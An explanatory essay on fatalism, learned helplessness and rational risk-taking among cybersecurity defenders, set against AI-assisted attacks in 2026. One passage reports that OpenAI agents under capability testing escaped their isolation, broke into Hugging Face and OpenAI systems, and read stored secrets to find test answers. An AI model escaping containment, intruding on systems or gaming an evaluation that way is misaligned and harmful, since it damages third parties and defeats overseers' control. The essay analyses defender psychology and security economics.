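# Fatalism and risk normalization among defenders facing advanced AI

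## What defenders expect, and why 2026 made it worse

Fatalism is the belief that a bad outcome will come whatever one does. Risk normalization happens when people live with a danger for so long that they stop seeing it as a sign that something is wrong. Both bear on computer security, because people in the field now commonly say that a breach (an intrusion that gives an attacker access to systems or data) is a matter of when, not if. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 gave them more reason to say so. It is much less clear how this expectation affects them, since they might spend less and watch less closely, or they might prepare better.

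A defender is anyone whose job is to protect an organization's systems, from the analyst who watches alerts to the executive who sets the security budget.

### What defenders do

Much of the work is prevention. Defenders decide who may log in to what, keep sensitive machines apart from exposed ones, and repair software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is a software update that closes it. Lake (2026) points out in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that it takes time to test a patch properly and get it to everyone affected, so many systems usually still lack the fix for a while after it exists.

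When prevention fails, defenders have to notice the intrusion, respond and recover. In July 2026, an attacker spread over a weekend through several internal systems at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The company published an account within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software sorted real signals from the daily noise and flagged the compromise. Staff then closed the flaw that had let the attacker in, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords and access keys. They also changed the alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

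Most of that list happened after the breach. The phrase "when, not if" covers both an intrusion that defenders catch in an hour and one they catch after a year, but the second can do far more damage.

### How "when, not if" became common speech

The idea was familiar well before people worried about AI attackers. In March 2012 Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told an audience that there are two kinds of companies, "those that have been hacked, and those that will be." The Associated Press (2012) noted that the rising interest in cyber-defense could mean good business for many of his listeners. Mueller himself wanted companies to report intrusions, and he promised that the FBI would respect their privacy if they did.

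As he was leaving the FBI, Shawn Henry, its top official on cyber crime, said of efforts to keep intruders out of corporate networks that "we are not winning", according to a US Department of Justice speech. He called the approach at the time "unsustainable".

Ciaran Martin, who ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used the exact phrase in January 2018, when he said it was "a matter of when, not if" the country would suffer a category one attack, the most serious grade on the British scale. *Major cyber attack on UK 'a matter of when, not if'* (Trendall, 2018) reported his view that Britain would be lucky to reach the end of the decade without one. The previous year, the WannaCry attack, which used ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays), had disrupted health services across the country, according to the magazine Prospect. *Threat of UK cyberattack as large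 as ever* (Trendall, 2019) reported that Martin's agency was still giving the warning in its title in April 2019, eight months before the decade ended.

Mueller and Martin made different claims. Mueller's covered every company and had no deadline, so a quiet year could not count against it. Martin warned of a single national emergency and gave a rough date. People have since blurred the two, and now use a warning about a rare catastrophe to describe ordinary business. A few speeches by senior officials also don't show what working analysts believed.

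### The events of 2026

On April 7 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable, but did not expect this head start to last long.

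That announcement changed defenders' estimates of how many vulnerabilities existed, though it involved no breach. Anthropic later used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that it had found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Someone has to check each one and then write, test and distribute a patch.

AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, running them as agents that worked through long tasks by themselves. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and made that public the next day.

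The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said safety would come from "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere," according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

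In 2024, researchers noticed some bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose server software is known. The bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team working with AI found a way to exploit them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes months of confidential work to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release on October 21. That day, governments and companies around the world took websites offline while they installed the patch. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects accounts of what happened. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, saw attacks soon after the announcement and went down. Its staff worked overnight to bring it back on repaired software.

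Security people were calling the month "Black October", a name that *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) attributes to the volume of attacks and the level of risk. On October 29, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms for *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most described dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent.

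That range is uncertain because some of the firms compared October with the same month of 2025 and others with the rest of 2026. Many of them also sell protection, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, but some were turning victims away, which suggests the demand was real. The cloud security company Wiz reported a threefold increase in requests to investigate suspected breaches, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since frightened people suspect more breaches. Lake also notes that some of the month's incidents were due to human error, not AI-equipped attackers. The rise was probably real and large, but its exact size is unknown.

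Most of the damage that people had expected from the PHP flaws in the first days did not happen. Whittaker admits expecting a first wave of mass hacks that never came. Attackers did use the flaws, though. On October 26 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed them as under active exploitation and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix affected systems. A great many servers elsewhere remained unpatched.

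The last event of the year came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and they have always been there. The companies had told the US government, withheld their methods, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public. A newer family of standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and does not share the flaws. Both companies had planned to switch to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

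*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the statement closed a week in which conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A defender might understandably take it badly, because replacing the cryptography under everything takes years, while a web server can be patched overnight. But the announcement came with a remedy that already exists and a date for putting it in place.

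### Three beliefs that sound alike

Mowshowitz describes a small conference in October where many people predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within six to twelve months. A defender who makes this prediction may hold any of three different beliefs.

One expectation is that a breach will come at some point. This forecast is probably correct for most sizable organizations, but it implies very little about whether effort is worthwhile. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of a breach each year, independently of other years. Over twenty years, its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If better patching halves the yearly chance to 10%, the twenty-year figure falls only to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the head of security can still reasonably say "when, not if." But the company should now expect two years with a breach instead of four, even before counting anything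 it does to make each breach less harmful. Defenders who follow the design rule "assume breach" take this belief as a reason to work, and plan as if an attacker is already inside.

Fatalism is the belief that nothing defenders do changes how likely a breach is or how bad it will be. Its opposite is perceived efficacy, the belief that an available action would reduce the harm and that one can take it. A defender may lack either part of this belief, thinking that patching no longer helps against attackers this fast, or that it helps a great deal but a staff of two will never get through all the patches. Henry's "We are not winning" comes closer to fatalism than anything Mueller or Martin said, but he was condemning the current approach and did not call all effort useless.

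Defenders can predict a crisis without becoming fatalistic about it. In *Dichotomies*, Casey Ellis (2026), who founded the security company Bugcrowd, calls a true crisis of mass exploitation "somewhat inevitable" but denies that this is a reason to give up. He regards panic and apathy as equally unproductive.

October's events don't settle whether defensive effort works, because nobody can say how much of the calm resulted from it. Whittaker credits the confidential early patching with sparing many servers, and Mowshowitz compares the episode to the year 2000 computer bug, which might have gone badly had people not done the work beforehand. But Whittaker also thinks defenders got lucky because the PHP flaws were difficult to exploit, and Ellis agrees that they were. This is a long-standing problem in security. Failures are vivid, but when a defense succeeds, people inside the organization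 see nothing happen, so defenders get little proof that their effort mattered.

The remaining belief is that the present level of risk is normal. A defender who holds it may be sure that more checking would catch more intruders but see no need for it, because this month looks like last month. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Reuters that work for defenders normally comes in ebb and flow, and that now "it's not really ebbing." Klarich still compares the new pattern with the old one and finds it strange, whereas a defender who had normalized the risk would no longer make that comparison.

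A fatalist needs evidence that some action works. A defender who has come to see the danger as normal needs a reminder of the earlier standard, and one who merely expects a breach may need nothing. A survey whose only question is whether a breach is inevitable cannot distinguish among the three.

### What one would have to measure

Whether expecting a breach does harm therefore depends on how defenders behave, and two kinds of behavior matter. The first is how much money and effort an organization puts into security, including its spending relative to its size, the number of security staff it employs, and how quickly it installs patches. Some of this can be measured directly, for example by counting how many systems met the three-day deadline for federal agencies in October.

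The second is detection and checking, measured by the share of intrusions that defenders find, the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery, and how often people look at the systems and alerts they are responsible for. In the July breach, for example, OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, according to OpenAI's timeline. Hugging Face had found the intrusion and published an account of it by July 16. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19.

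Neither kind of number is enough to show whether fatalism reduces defenders' effort. A bad breach tends to raise both the expectation of another and the security budget, so the two can rise together even if the expectation by itself reduces effort. Detected intrusions may increase because attackers are more active or because defenders are watching more closely. The useful comparisons are between defenders who face similar threats but hold different beliefs about them. If fatalism reduces effort, defenders who think their efforts are futile should spend less, patch later and check less often than equally threatened defenders who also expect a breach but think they can limit it.

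## The case that repeated defeat teaches defenders to stop trying

People who think the phrase "when, not if" does harm often blame learned helplessness, the passivity that follows bad events one could not control. In their account, a security team patches systems, monitors them and trains colleagues, but attackers still get in. After enough defeats, the team concludes that its work makes no difference and stops trying. If this is learned helplessness, the team will still not try when it is given a defense that works, whereas a team that had only lacked good options would adopt it.

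### The experiments of 1967

The theory began with an accidental finding at the University of Pennsylvania. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall that two graduate students paired a tone with electric shocks to dogs' feet and found that most of the dogs later failed to learn a very easy way to escape shock. In 1967 Overmier and Seligman found the same failure without the tone. They suspected the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. But the dogs had received 64 shocks, so they might instead have been exhausted or used to the pain.

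In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) separated the effects of shock from the effects of having no control over it. They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Each dog in the escape group hung in a cloth hammock with a panel on either side of its head. It received 64 shocks, about a minute and a half apart, and could end each one by pressing a panel. Dogs in the yoked group received shocks of matching length, but their panels did nothing. The untreated group received no shocks at this stage.

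A day later, the experimenters put every dog in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier in time, or end it by jumping late. If a dog had not jumped within a minute, the trial stopped. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials, compared with one untreated dog and none from the escape group. When the experimenters tested the six again a week later, five failed in every trial.

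The escape group received the same shocks as the yoked group but did no worse than dogs that had received none, so the shocks alone could not explain the failures. One weakness is that the experimenters dropped two dogs from the escape group that never learned to press the panel, which could have removed slow learners from that group only. But when they tested one of the two in the shuttle box, it escaped normally.

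In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the shuttle box barrier before they received any inescapable shocks in the hammock. When they returned to the shuttle box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had the hammock shocks. Their earlier success also made them more persistent in the hammock, where they pressed the panels more than dogs without that success, even though pressing did nothing.

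The effect was strong but far from universal. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviewed about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. When escape later became possible, two thirds never learned to do it, while the other third behaved normally. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shocks also failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained these differences.

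They also gave an exact definition of control. A subject controls an outcome if some action changes its probability:

P(outcome | action) ≠ P(outcome | no action)

An outcome is uncontrollable if the two probabilities are equal for every action the subject can take. So a subject can fail often and still have control, as long as its actions change the odds.

Experimenters soon found something similar in people. Hiroto (1974) reproduced the effect with loud noise in place of shocks, and people told that the task depended on chance were more helpless than people told that it took skill. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) produced it in college students, using insoluble problems as well as inescapable noise.

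### Why the theory turned around

After a single session of inescapable shock, the yoked dogs' passivity usually wore off within two or three days. This quick recovery is strange if the dogs had learned that their actions were useless, which was the standard reading for decades. (The dogs that failed again after a week had by then also failed repeatedly in the shuttle box.) Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, got an effect that lasted a week by repeating the shock sessions with gaps between them.

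In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their earlier explanation. They now held that passivity is an unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and that an animal can learn that it has control, which prevents the passivity.

Baratta and colleagues set out the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats. Prolonged shock strongly excites a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, and the serotonin suppresses escape and heightens fear. When a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When experimenters silenced that part of the cortex in rats with a working wheel, the rats learned to turn it just as fast, but afterwards they behaved like rats that had never had control. When experimenters stimulated the same region during inescapable shock, the rats later escaped well. The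 later effects of shock therefore depended on whether this circuit was active, regardless of whether the rat had control.

Rats that had controlled a shock in adolescence were still protected eight weeks later. Female rats turned the wheel that stopped the shock as well as males did, but got no protection from it. They seemed to learn the response as a habit, without tracking what it achieved. Nobody yet knows whether humans show a similar sex difference.

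The revision changes the advice for defenders. Under the original theory, the uncontrollable breach did the damage, so a manager should shield staff from defeat. Under the revised theory, shielding them teaches them nothing. Suppose a team has gone ten years without an intrusion, through luck or because a supplier's product stopped every attack unnoticed. The team has had no chance to learn what its own work can do, and its first bad month could overwhelm it. A team that has lived through a breach and seen its own actions limit the damage should cope better with the next one. Hugging Face's staff, who found the July intruder and removed it within days, had the kind of experience that ought to protect people.

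Success may also help people who have already given up. Seligman, Maier and Geer (*Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, 1968) reversed helplessness in dogs by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock. The nearest equivalent in security might be a drill in which the team has to find and remove a hired intruder. This extrapolates a long way from results in dogs and rats, and no one seems to have tried such drills as a treatment for helplessness in security teams.

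### Workplaces that teach people to fail

In 1982 Martinko and Gardner brought the idea into the study of organizations in *Learned helplessness*. They proposed that formal organizations often unintentionally condition their employees to fail, and that the passivity frequently continues after circumstances change and success becomes possible. By this account, a passive workforce is helpless only if the organization has cut the link between effort and success and the passivity outlasts the arrangement that caused it.

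Researchers can detect learned helplessness in ordinary workplaces. Campbell and Martinko (1998), in *An Integrative Attributional Perspective of Empowerment and Learned Helplessness*, used interviews, questionnaires and observation, and all three distinguished helpless employees from empowered ones. The two groups differed in their explanations of events, expectations, emotions and behavior. Later theory emphasizes the explanations. As *When hope falls short* summarizes it, helplessness gets worse when people attribute failure to causes that are their own fault, permanent and present everywhere.

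Some security operations centers, where analysts watch alerts, seem likely to produce this kind of helplessness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of what influences incident response, collects findings about analysts stuck with high volumes of repetitive work and judged by metrics that they and their managers dispute. In one finding, analysts who made the work more efficient by reducing the number of alerts could expect management to reduce the number of analysts. Their position is worse than that of the yoked dogs, whose panels did nothing, because the analysts' effort can harm them.

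*SoK* also links frequent incidents and vulnerabilities to lower optimism and morale among professionals. Low morale fits the helplessness account, but it is much weaker evidence than a finding that people have stopped using defenses that work.

### What researchers have found in security

The most often cited study concerns ordinary computer users. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including Brian Stanton and Mary Theofanos, interviewed 40 of them about online security and published the results in 2016. The researchers had not asked about weariness but kept hearing about it, and they named it security fatigue, a reluctance to deal with computer security. Cloud Security Alliance puts the share of participants who brought it up at 63%. The researchers reported feelings of "resignation, loss of control, fatalism, risk minimization, and decision avoidance,"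 according to CyberScoop's *NIST study warns on cyber 'security fatigue'*. The same article notes that the sample does not represent the US population. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) dates the interviews to early 2011.

People understandably quote the study because fatalism is on its list, but the participants had mostly not been through anything like the dogs' experience. NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* reports that many knew nobody who had ever been hacked. The number of passwords and decisions wore them down. Some did ask how they could protect their data when large organizations kept getting breached, which is closer to helplessness, though the defeats they had in mind were other people's.

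Other work on users and students is more tentative. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) says one might argue that the public accepts attacks out of learned helplessness, but it did not measure this. *Confident yet Concerned* (2026) surveyed computing students, some of whom will become defenders, and found interest in security but a lack of confidence. It proposes that future work study an emerging attitude of resignation.

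The NIST group found nearly the opposite among professionals. In *Be Prepared*, Theofanos, Stanton and colleagues (2017) interviewed 23 US government security experts and 21 members of the public. The experts trusted nothing online, and some said they never felt safe there, but they had plans for avoiding trouble or recovering from it and expressed little fear. "I'm confident that no matter what happens, I'll be able to recover," one said. The members of the public trusted far more, planned far less, and spoke of anxiety and helplessness.

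So people can expect the worst and still believe in their own efforts, which counts against any claim that expecting a breach is enough to make someone helpless. The interviews are weaker evidence about an analyst on a night shift, because these experts wrote security guidance for the federal government and had served in it for 14 years on average. People who had lost heart could have left long before. The interviewers also asked about times the experts had felt at risk in their personal lives, not at work. An expert who can restore a home laptop from a backup may feel much less sure of a hospital's network.

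In Australia, Cybermindz, a non-profit that works on the mental health of security staff, reported in 2022 that security workers scored lower than both the general population and frontline health workers on professional efficacy, the part of a standard burnout questionnaire that covers how well people think they are doing their jobs. The sample was 119 people, according to Information Age. Cybermindz later studied 275 participants in its own training. IT Brief Australia reports that 11% had worryingly low efficacy scores before the training and 2% afterwards. The 11% suggests that most security workers do not have this problem, and Cybermindz had an interest in finding a low figure afterwards because it was assessing its own course.

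Professional efficacy is also the wrong measure of learned helplessness, because it reflects how good defenders think they are at their job rather than whether they think anyone can stop attackers. Learned helplessness requires both a belief that action makes no difference and passivity when an effective action is available. No published study appears to have shown both together in professional defenders.

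### The practitioners' version

Practitioners have made the argument with more confidence. Geer wrote in *What enterprises should do when helpless employees lose hope* (2015) that employees hit by too many successful attacks could come to feel helpless. *Learned helplessness is hurting the security industry*, a Venture in Security essay from before the attacks of 2026, criticizes the profession's favorite sayings. The writer had spent several years collecting remarks they found annoying, and concluded that all of them came from learned helplessness.

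One of them is "It's not if, it's when." The essay grants that people who say this mean well and want companies to prepare, but argues that it normalizes defeat over time. Another is that attackers need to be right only once while defenders must always be right. The essay answers that an intruder has to get through several layers and can give itself away at each, so a defender may need to be right only once to catch it. The essay adds that success also depends on how fast a team detects, responds and recovers, all of which the team can improve.

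The essay's argument about money, by contrast, involves a hypothetical executive who hears that a breach is certain whatever the company does and therefore spends just enough to comply with regulations. That executive has made a calculation and need not feel helpless, so the remedy would be better information about what security spending achieves.

*Cybersecurity Fatalism*, by Dan Petro, an engineer at the security company Bishop Fox, describes fatalists as believing that everything can be hacked given time and resources, and concluding that defenders can only slow attackers down. Petro replies that some defenses stop an attack outright. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Modern programming frameworks can prevent this by keeping what a user types separate from the commands. A fatalist leaves the vulnerability in place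 and puts a filter in front of it, or doesn't bother to patch because another bug will turn up next month.

Petro writes that this happens far more than people would think, but gives no figures. The fatalists he describes still buy products and stack up weak defenses, unlike the dogs that lay down in the shuttle-box experiments. If he is right, fatalism could badly weaken the protection a security budget buys without reducing the budget itself.

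Both essays blame what defenders tell each other, whereas the animals in the laboratory became helpless because of what happened to them. Hiroto's experiment offers the essays some support, because just telling people that a task depended on chance made them more helpless. A slogan repeated at conferences might have the same effect. But the essays rest on their authors' experience of the industry, and neither compares teams that believe the slogans with teams that don't.

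### How closely a security team resembles the laboratory

By Maier and Seligman's definition, most defenders have control, because what they do changes the odds of a breach. But suppose better patching cuts a company's yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. Its staff would struggle to learn from experience that the patching helped. Over five years the company would still have a 41% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.9⁵), while a company without the better patching would have a 33% chance of none (0.8⁵). By contrast, the dogs in the escape group had 64 chances in about an hour and a half to notice that the panel worked.

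Delayed feedback makes the learning even harder. In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman describe rats that had been exposed to inescapable shock and later learned a simple escape as well as other rats, provided the shock ended as soon as they responded. When it ended three seconds later, they failed to learn, while rats with no earlier exposure still learned. A defender may wait months to find out whether a patch mattered, and usually never finds out.

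This is the best argument for the helplessness account, and the 2016 revision makes it stronger. If people become passive under prolonged trouble unless they detect that their actions work, then a job with constant trouble and invisible successes puts them at risk. The silenced rats turned a working wheel and got no benefit from it, and a team whose software blocks thousands of attacks unseen may be in a similar position. But an attack that nobody notices doesn't feel like a defeat either, and many teams go years without a serious breach. Those teams don't meet the revised theory's other condition, that the bad events be prolonged.

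Defenders also have some advantages over the dogs. They can quit, and they arrive with training and earlier successes, the kind of experience that protected the dogs in the second experiment. They also see small wins, such as locking an account before a thief uses it. The passivity may not spread far. According to *Predicting when uncontrollability will produce performance deficits* (1982), its spread depends on how similar the new task seems to the uncontrollable one. A team that has lost repeatedly to stolen passwords might still patch its servers diligently, unless it believes everything is equally hackable.

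In an organization, the person who suffers the defeats often does not decide how to respond to them. An analyst may spend a month answering alerts while an executive sets the budget. Learned helplessness therefore more plausibly explains why analysts watch less closely than why organizations spend less. Some analysts will also be right that they can do nothing, because they lack the authority to take a system offline or the staff to fix it. To distinguish their situation from learned helplessness, researchers would have to give them that authority and staff and see whether they used them.

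The PHP fix of October 2026 was fairly close to such a test, because it gave defenders something that worked after months of alarming news. Many defenders rushed to install it, which people in the condition of the yoked dogs would not have done. But nobody seems to have asked the people whose servers stayed unpatched whether they had given up, were short of time or hadn't heard about the fix.

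## The case that giving up can be a rational response to high risk

A defender who leaves a server unpatched may have calculated that the patch would barely change the chance of a breach, because attackers have many other ways in and most of them work. Economists call it rational fatalism when people take fewer precautions because they think the risk is so high that one more would make little difference. From the outside it can look just like learned helplessness, but it should go away once the person is told the risk is lower and believes it.

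### One more exposure

Much of the research concerns HIV. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, imagines a person who has n exposures to the virus, each with the same independent chance x of infecting them. The chance that at least one does so is

P = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ

If this person comes to believe that x is higher than they thought, another exposure looks more dangerous, which is a reason to avoid it. But the exposures they have already had or cannot avoid later also look more dangerous, and another exposure can only harm them if none of those infects them. The first effect is stronger when x is low, so people should become more careful as x rises, until x is so high that they will probably be infected whatever they do and should become less careful.

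The switch comes at x = 1 − exp(−1/n), which is 63% for one exposure and 22% for four. Both values give a P of 63%. So whatever the number of exposures, a further rise in x reduces caution once the overall chance of harm passes 63%.

Anyone who says that a breach is a matter of when, not if, probably puts the risk above the 63% threshold, at least over a long enough period. At a 20% chance of a breach each year, a company's cumulative risk passes 63% in the fifth year, but its risk for the coming year alone is far below that. On this model, a defender who thinks in decades has more reason for fatalism than one who plans a year at a time, even if they face the same attackers.

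In an example with invented numbers, a company cannot avoid four attacks and is deciding whether to put an old server on the internet, which would bring a fifth. The fifth attack matters only if the other four fail, so if each attack has a chance x of success, the fifth adds x(1 − x)⁴ to the chance of a breach. That is 6.6 percentage points when x is 10%, 8.2 points at 20%, and 3.1 points at 50%. The peak is at 20% rather than 22% because Kerwin's formula allows fractions of an attack and this example does not. A defender who raises their estimate of x from 20% to 50% therefore has less reason to keep the old server offline.

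Defenders still have some reason to take precautions. If a breach would cost $10 million, cutting its probability by 3.1 percentage points is worth about $310,000. The model predicts less caution, but it justifies taking none only when the precaution costs more than its remaining benefit is worth.

An increase in the number of attacks is even more discouraging, because it has no tipping point. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, preventing one lowers the chance that any succeeds by 6.6 percentage points when four others are unavoidable, but by only 1.2 points when twenty others are. If AI lets attackers launch many more attacks, each one that a defender prevents will matter less.

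Most security work, however, makes many attacks less likely to succeed, as a company-wide patch or a second check at login does. Suppose a company faces five attacks, each with a 50% chance of success. Blocking one of them lowers the chance of a breach by 3.1 points, but halving the success rate of all five lowers it by 21 points, from 97% to 76%. Even these broad precautions lose much of their value when the risk is extreme. If each attack starts with a 90% chance, halving it only lowers the chance of a breach from near certainty to 95%. So giving up is much easier to justify when the alternative is fixing servers one at a time than when it is a measure that protects everything at once.

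### The trial in Malawi

Kerwin tested the model in 2012 in the Zomba district of southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. Someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching the virus in a year, or roughly one in a thousand per act. The median participant overstated the risk per act by a factor of nearly a thousand, and almost half thought a single exposure was certain to infect. The local school textbook mentioned the transmission rate only once, in a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

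The trial covered 70 villages, half of them chosen at random to receive information. Interviewers surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults, and in the chosen villages they ended the survey by explaining the 10% figure. One to four months later they found 1,292 of the participants again.

The information made HIV seem less dangerous and, as one might expect, sexual activity in the previous week rose by 11% on average. But Kerwin had ranked people by how dangerous they originally thought one unprotected act with a new partner would be. The same information cut sexual activity by nearly 50% in the most pessimistic tenth, while activity in the other nine tenths rose or did not clearly change.

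Further results support the explanation. The cut was much larger among pessimists who had been more sexually active before the trial, as expected if more exposures make people surer that they are infected. Pessimists who received no information were also less likely than other people to say they had taken an HIV test, and receiving the information raised pessimists' reported testing rate by about 25 percentage points. That increase is probably overstated, because other research in the district found that people report far more tests than clinics record. But it makes sense that someone sure of the result would skip the test, and a defender who is sure that an intruder is already inside might similarly not bother to look.

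Pessimists who saw no chance that they already had HIV also became more careful, and the difference between them and the rest was not statistically significant. Kerwin takes this to mean that people's expected future exposures mattered more than their past ones. If that also holds in security, a defender who has never suffered a breach could become fatalistic from forecasts alone. Such a defender is harder to explain with the helplessness account, which attributes fatalism to past defeats.

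The evidence has some weaknesses. The most pessimistic tenth contained only 112 people, who reported their own behavior. Average acts per week fell from 1.7 to 0.9 among those who received the information and rose from 1.9 to 2.6 among those who did not, so the rise accounts for almost half of the gap between the two changes. Kerwin's measure of pessimism also combined beliefs about how easily HIV spreads with beliefs about how common it is, and when Kerwin separated them, the pattern came from beliefs about how common it is.

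The tipping point was also far higher than the formula predicts for anyone with several exposures. People reversed their behavior only when they put the risk of a single act above 80%, and the change was abrupt, whereas the formula predicts a gradual one. Kerwin suggests that they may have followed a rule of thumb that a person is safe below some amount of exposure and certain to be infected above it. The trial is good evidence that very pessimistic people can respond to a higher perceived risk by taking more risk, but much weaker evidence that they do so by anything like the calculation in the model.

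These people reasoned sensibly from a false risk estimate, so correcting it helped them. In *Fatalism and its Effect on Behavior* (University of Michigan), Kerwin concludes that "overstating the risks of an activity too much can backfire." That is a fair warning to anyone who uses fear to sell security products, but it is less useful to a defender whose high estimate is correct, because accurate information would only confirm it.

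### The same effect in a pandemic

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, run over four days in March 2020. On average, participants thought one person with the virus would infect 28 others, while expert estimates ranged from one to six. The researchers told one group that the number was two and another that it was five, both of which studies at the time supported, and gave a control group neither figure.

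People who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. For each additional person they thought a carrier would infect, they became 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk. They also became 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands frequently if the outbreak was still going on two months later. The experiment found no clear effect on willingness to work from home.

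These effects are small. About 94% of the people who heard "two" said they would avoid people at high risk, and the share was only about 2.5 percentage points lower among those who heard "five". The researchers argue that the effects could still add up, because so many people overestimated the number by 20 or more. However, they measured only what people said they would do, and it is easy to say you will wash your hands and then not do it.

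Kerwin cites the experiment as a sign that fatalism extends beyond HIV, but notes that it doesn't show the pattern the model predicts, in which only people who start with very high estimates of the risk give up. Akesson and colleagues found hints of fatalism at nearly every level of starting belief, but they recorded starting beliefs for only half the participants, and the results for the separate groups were not statistically significant. They also mention another explanation, that people who think a virus is unstoppable may see less point in protecting others from it.

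Their own model is easier to apply to a decision such as whether to install a patch. Let p be the chance of catching the virus even with precautions, and q the chance of catching it from friends by continuing to socialize. Staying at home lowers the risk by q(1 − p). Bad news raises both p and q, and people become less careful if the rise in p outweighs the rise in q. If both rise equally, people can become less careful only if someone who takes no precautions faces at least a 75% chance of infection. If p rises faster, fatalism can begin at a much lower risk.

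In security, p might be the chance that an attacker gets in through a flaw nobody knows about, and q the chance of getting in through a known flaw that the company has not patched. Suppose a defender puts p at 20% and q at 50%, so that patching lowers the chance of a breach by 40 points. Then Anthropic's April 2026 announcement persuades them that unknown flaws are far more common than they thought, and they raise p to 60% and q to 70%. Patching now lowers the chance of a breach by only 28 points, although the known flaw has become more dangerous. If such news also leads software makers to fix the unknown flaws, p falls and patching becomes more worthwhile again.

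### When security spending stops paying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, reached a similar conclusion without any reference to disease. They asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a list of customers. Call v the vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that an attack happens. If spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S, the company gains

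(v − S)L − z

It should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. The total depends on how S falls as z rises, for which Gordon and Loeb offered two possible formulas.

In the exponent formula, S = v^(az + 1), where a measures how productive the spending is. If the company spends enough to make az equal 1, it squares its vulnerability. This cuts a vulnerability of 50% to 25%, but it cuts 90% only to 81%, and 99% only to 98%. The first dollar pays for itself only if

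−a v ln(v) L > 1

The left side is largest when v is about 0.37 and shrinks toward zero at both ends. If aL is 10, spending pays when v is between about 0.03 and 0.89. A company below that range is already safe enough, and one above it would have to spend more than it could expect to save. Gordon and Loeb's example uses a less productive defense, with aL equal to 4, which narrows the range to between about 0.1 and 0.7. If aL is below about 2.7, spending never pays.

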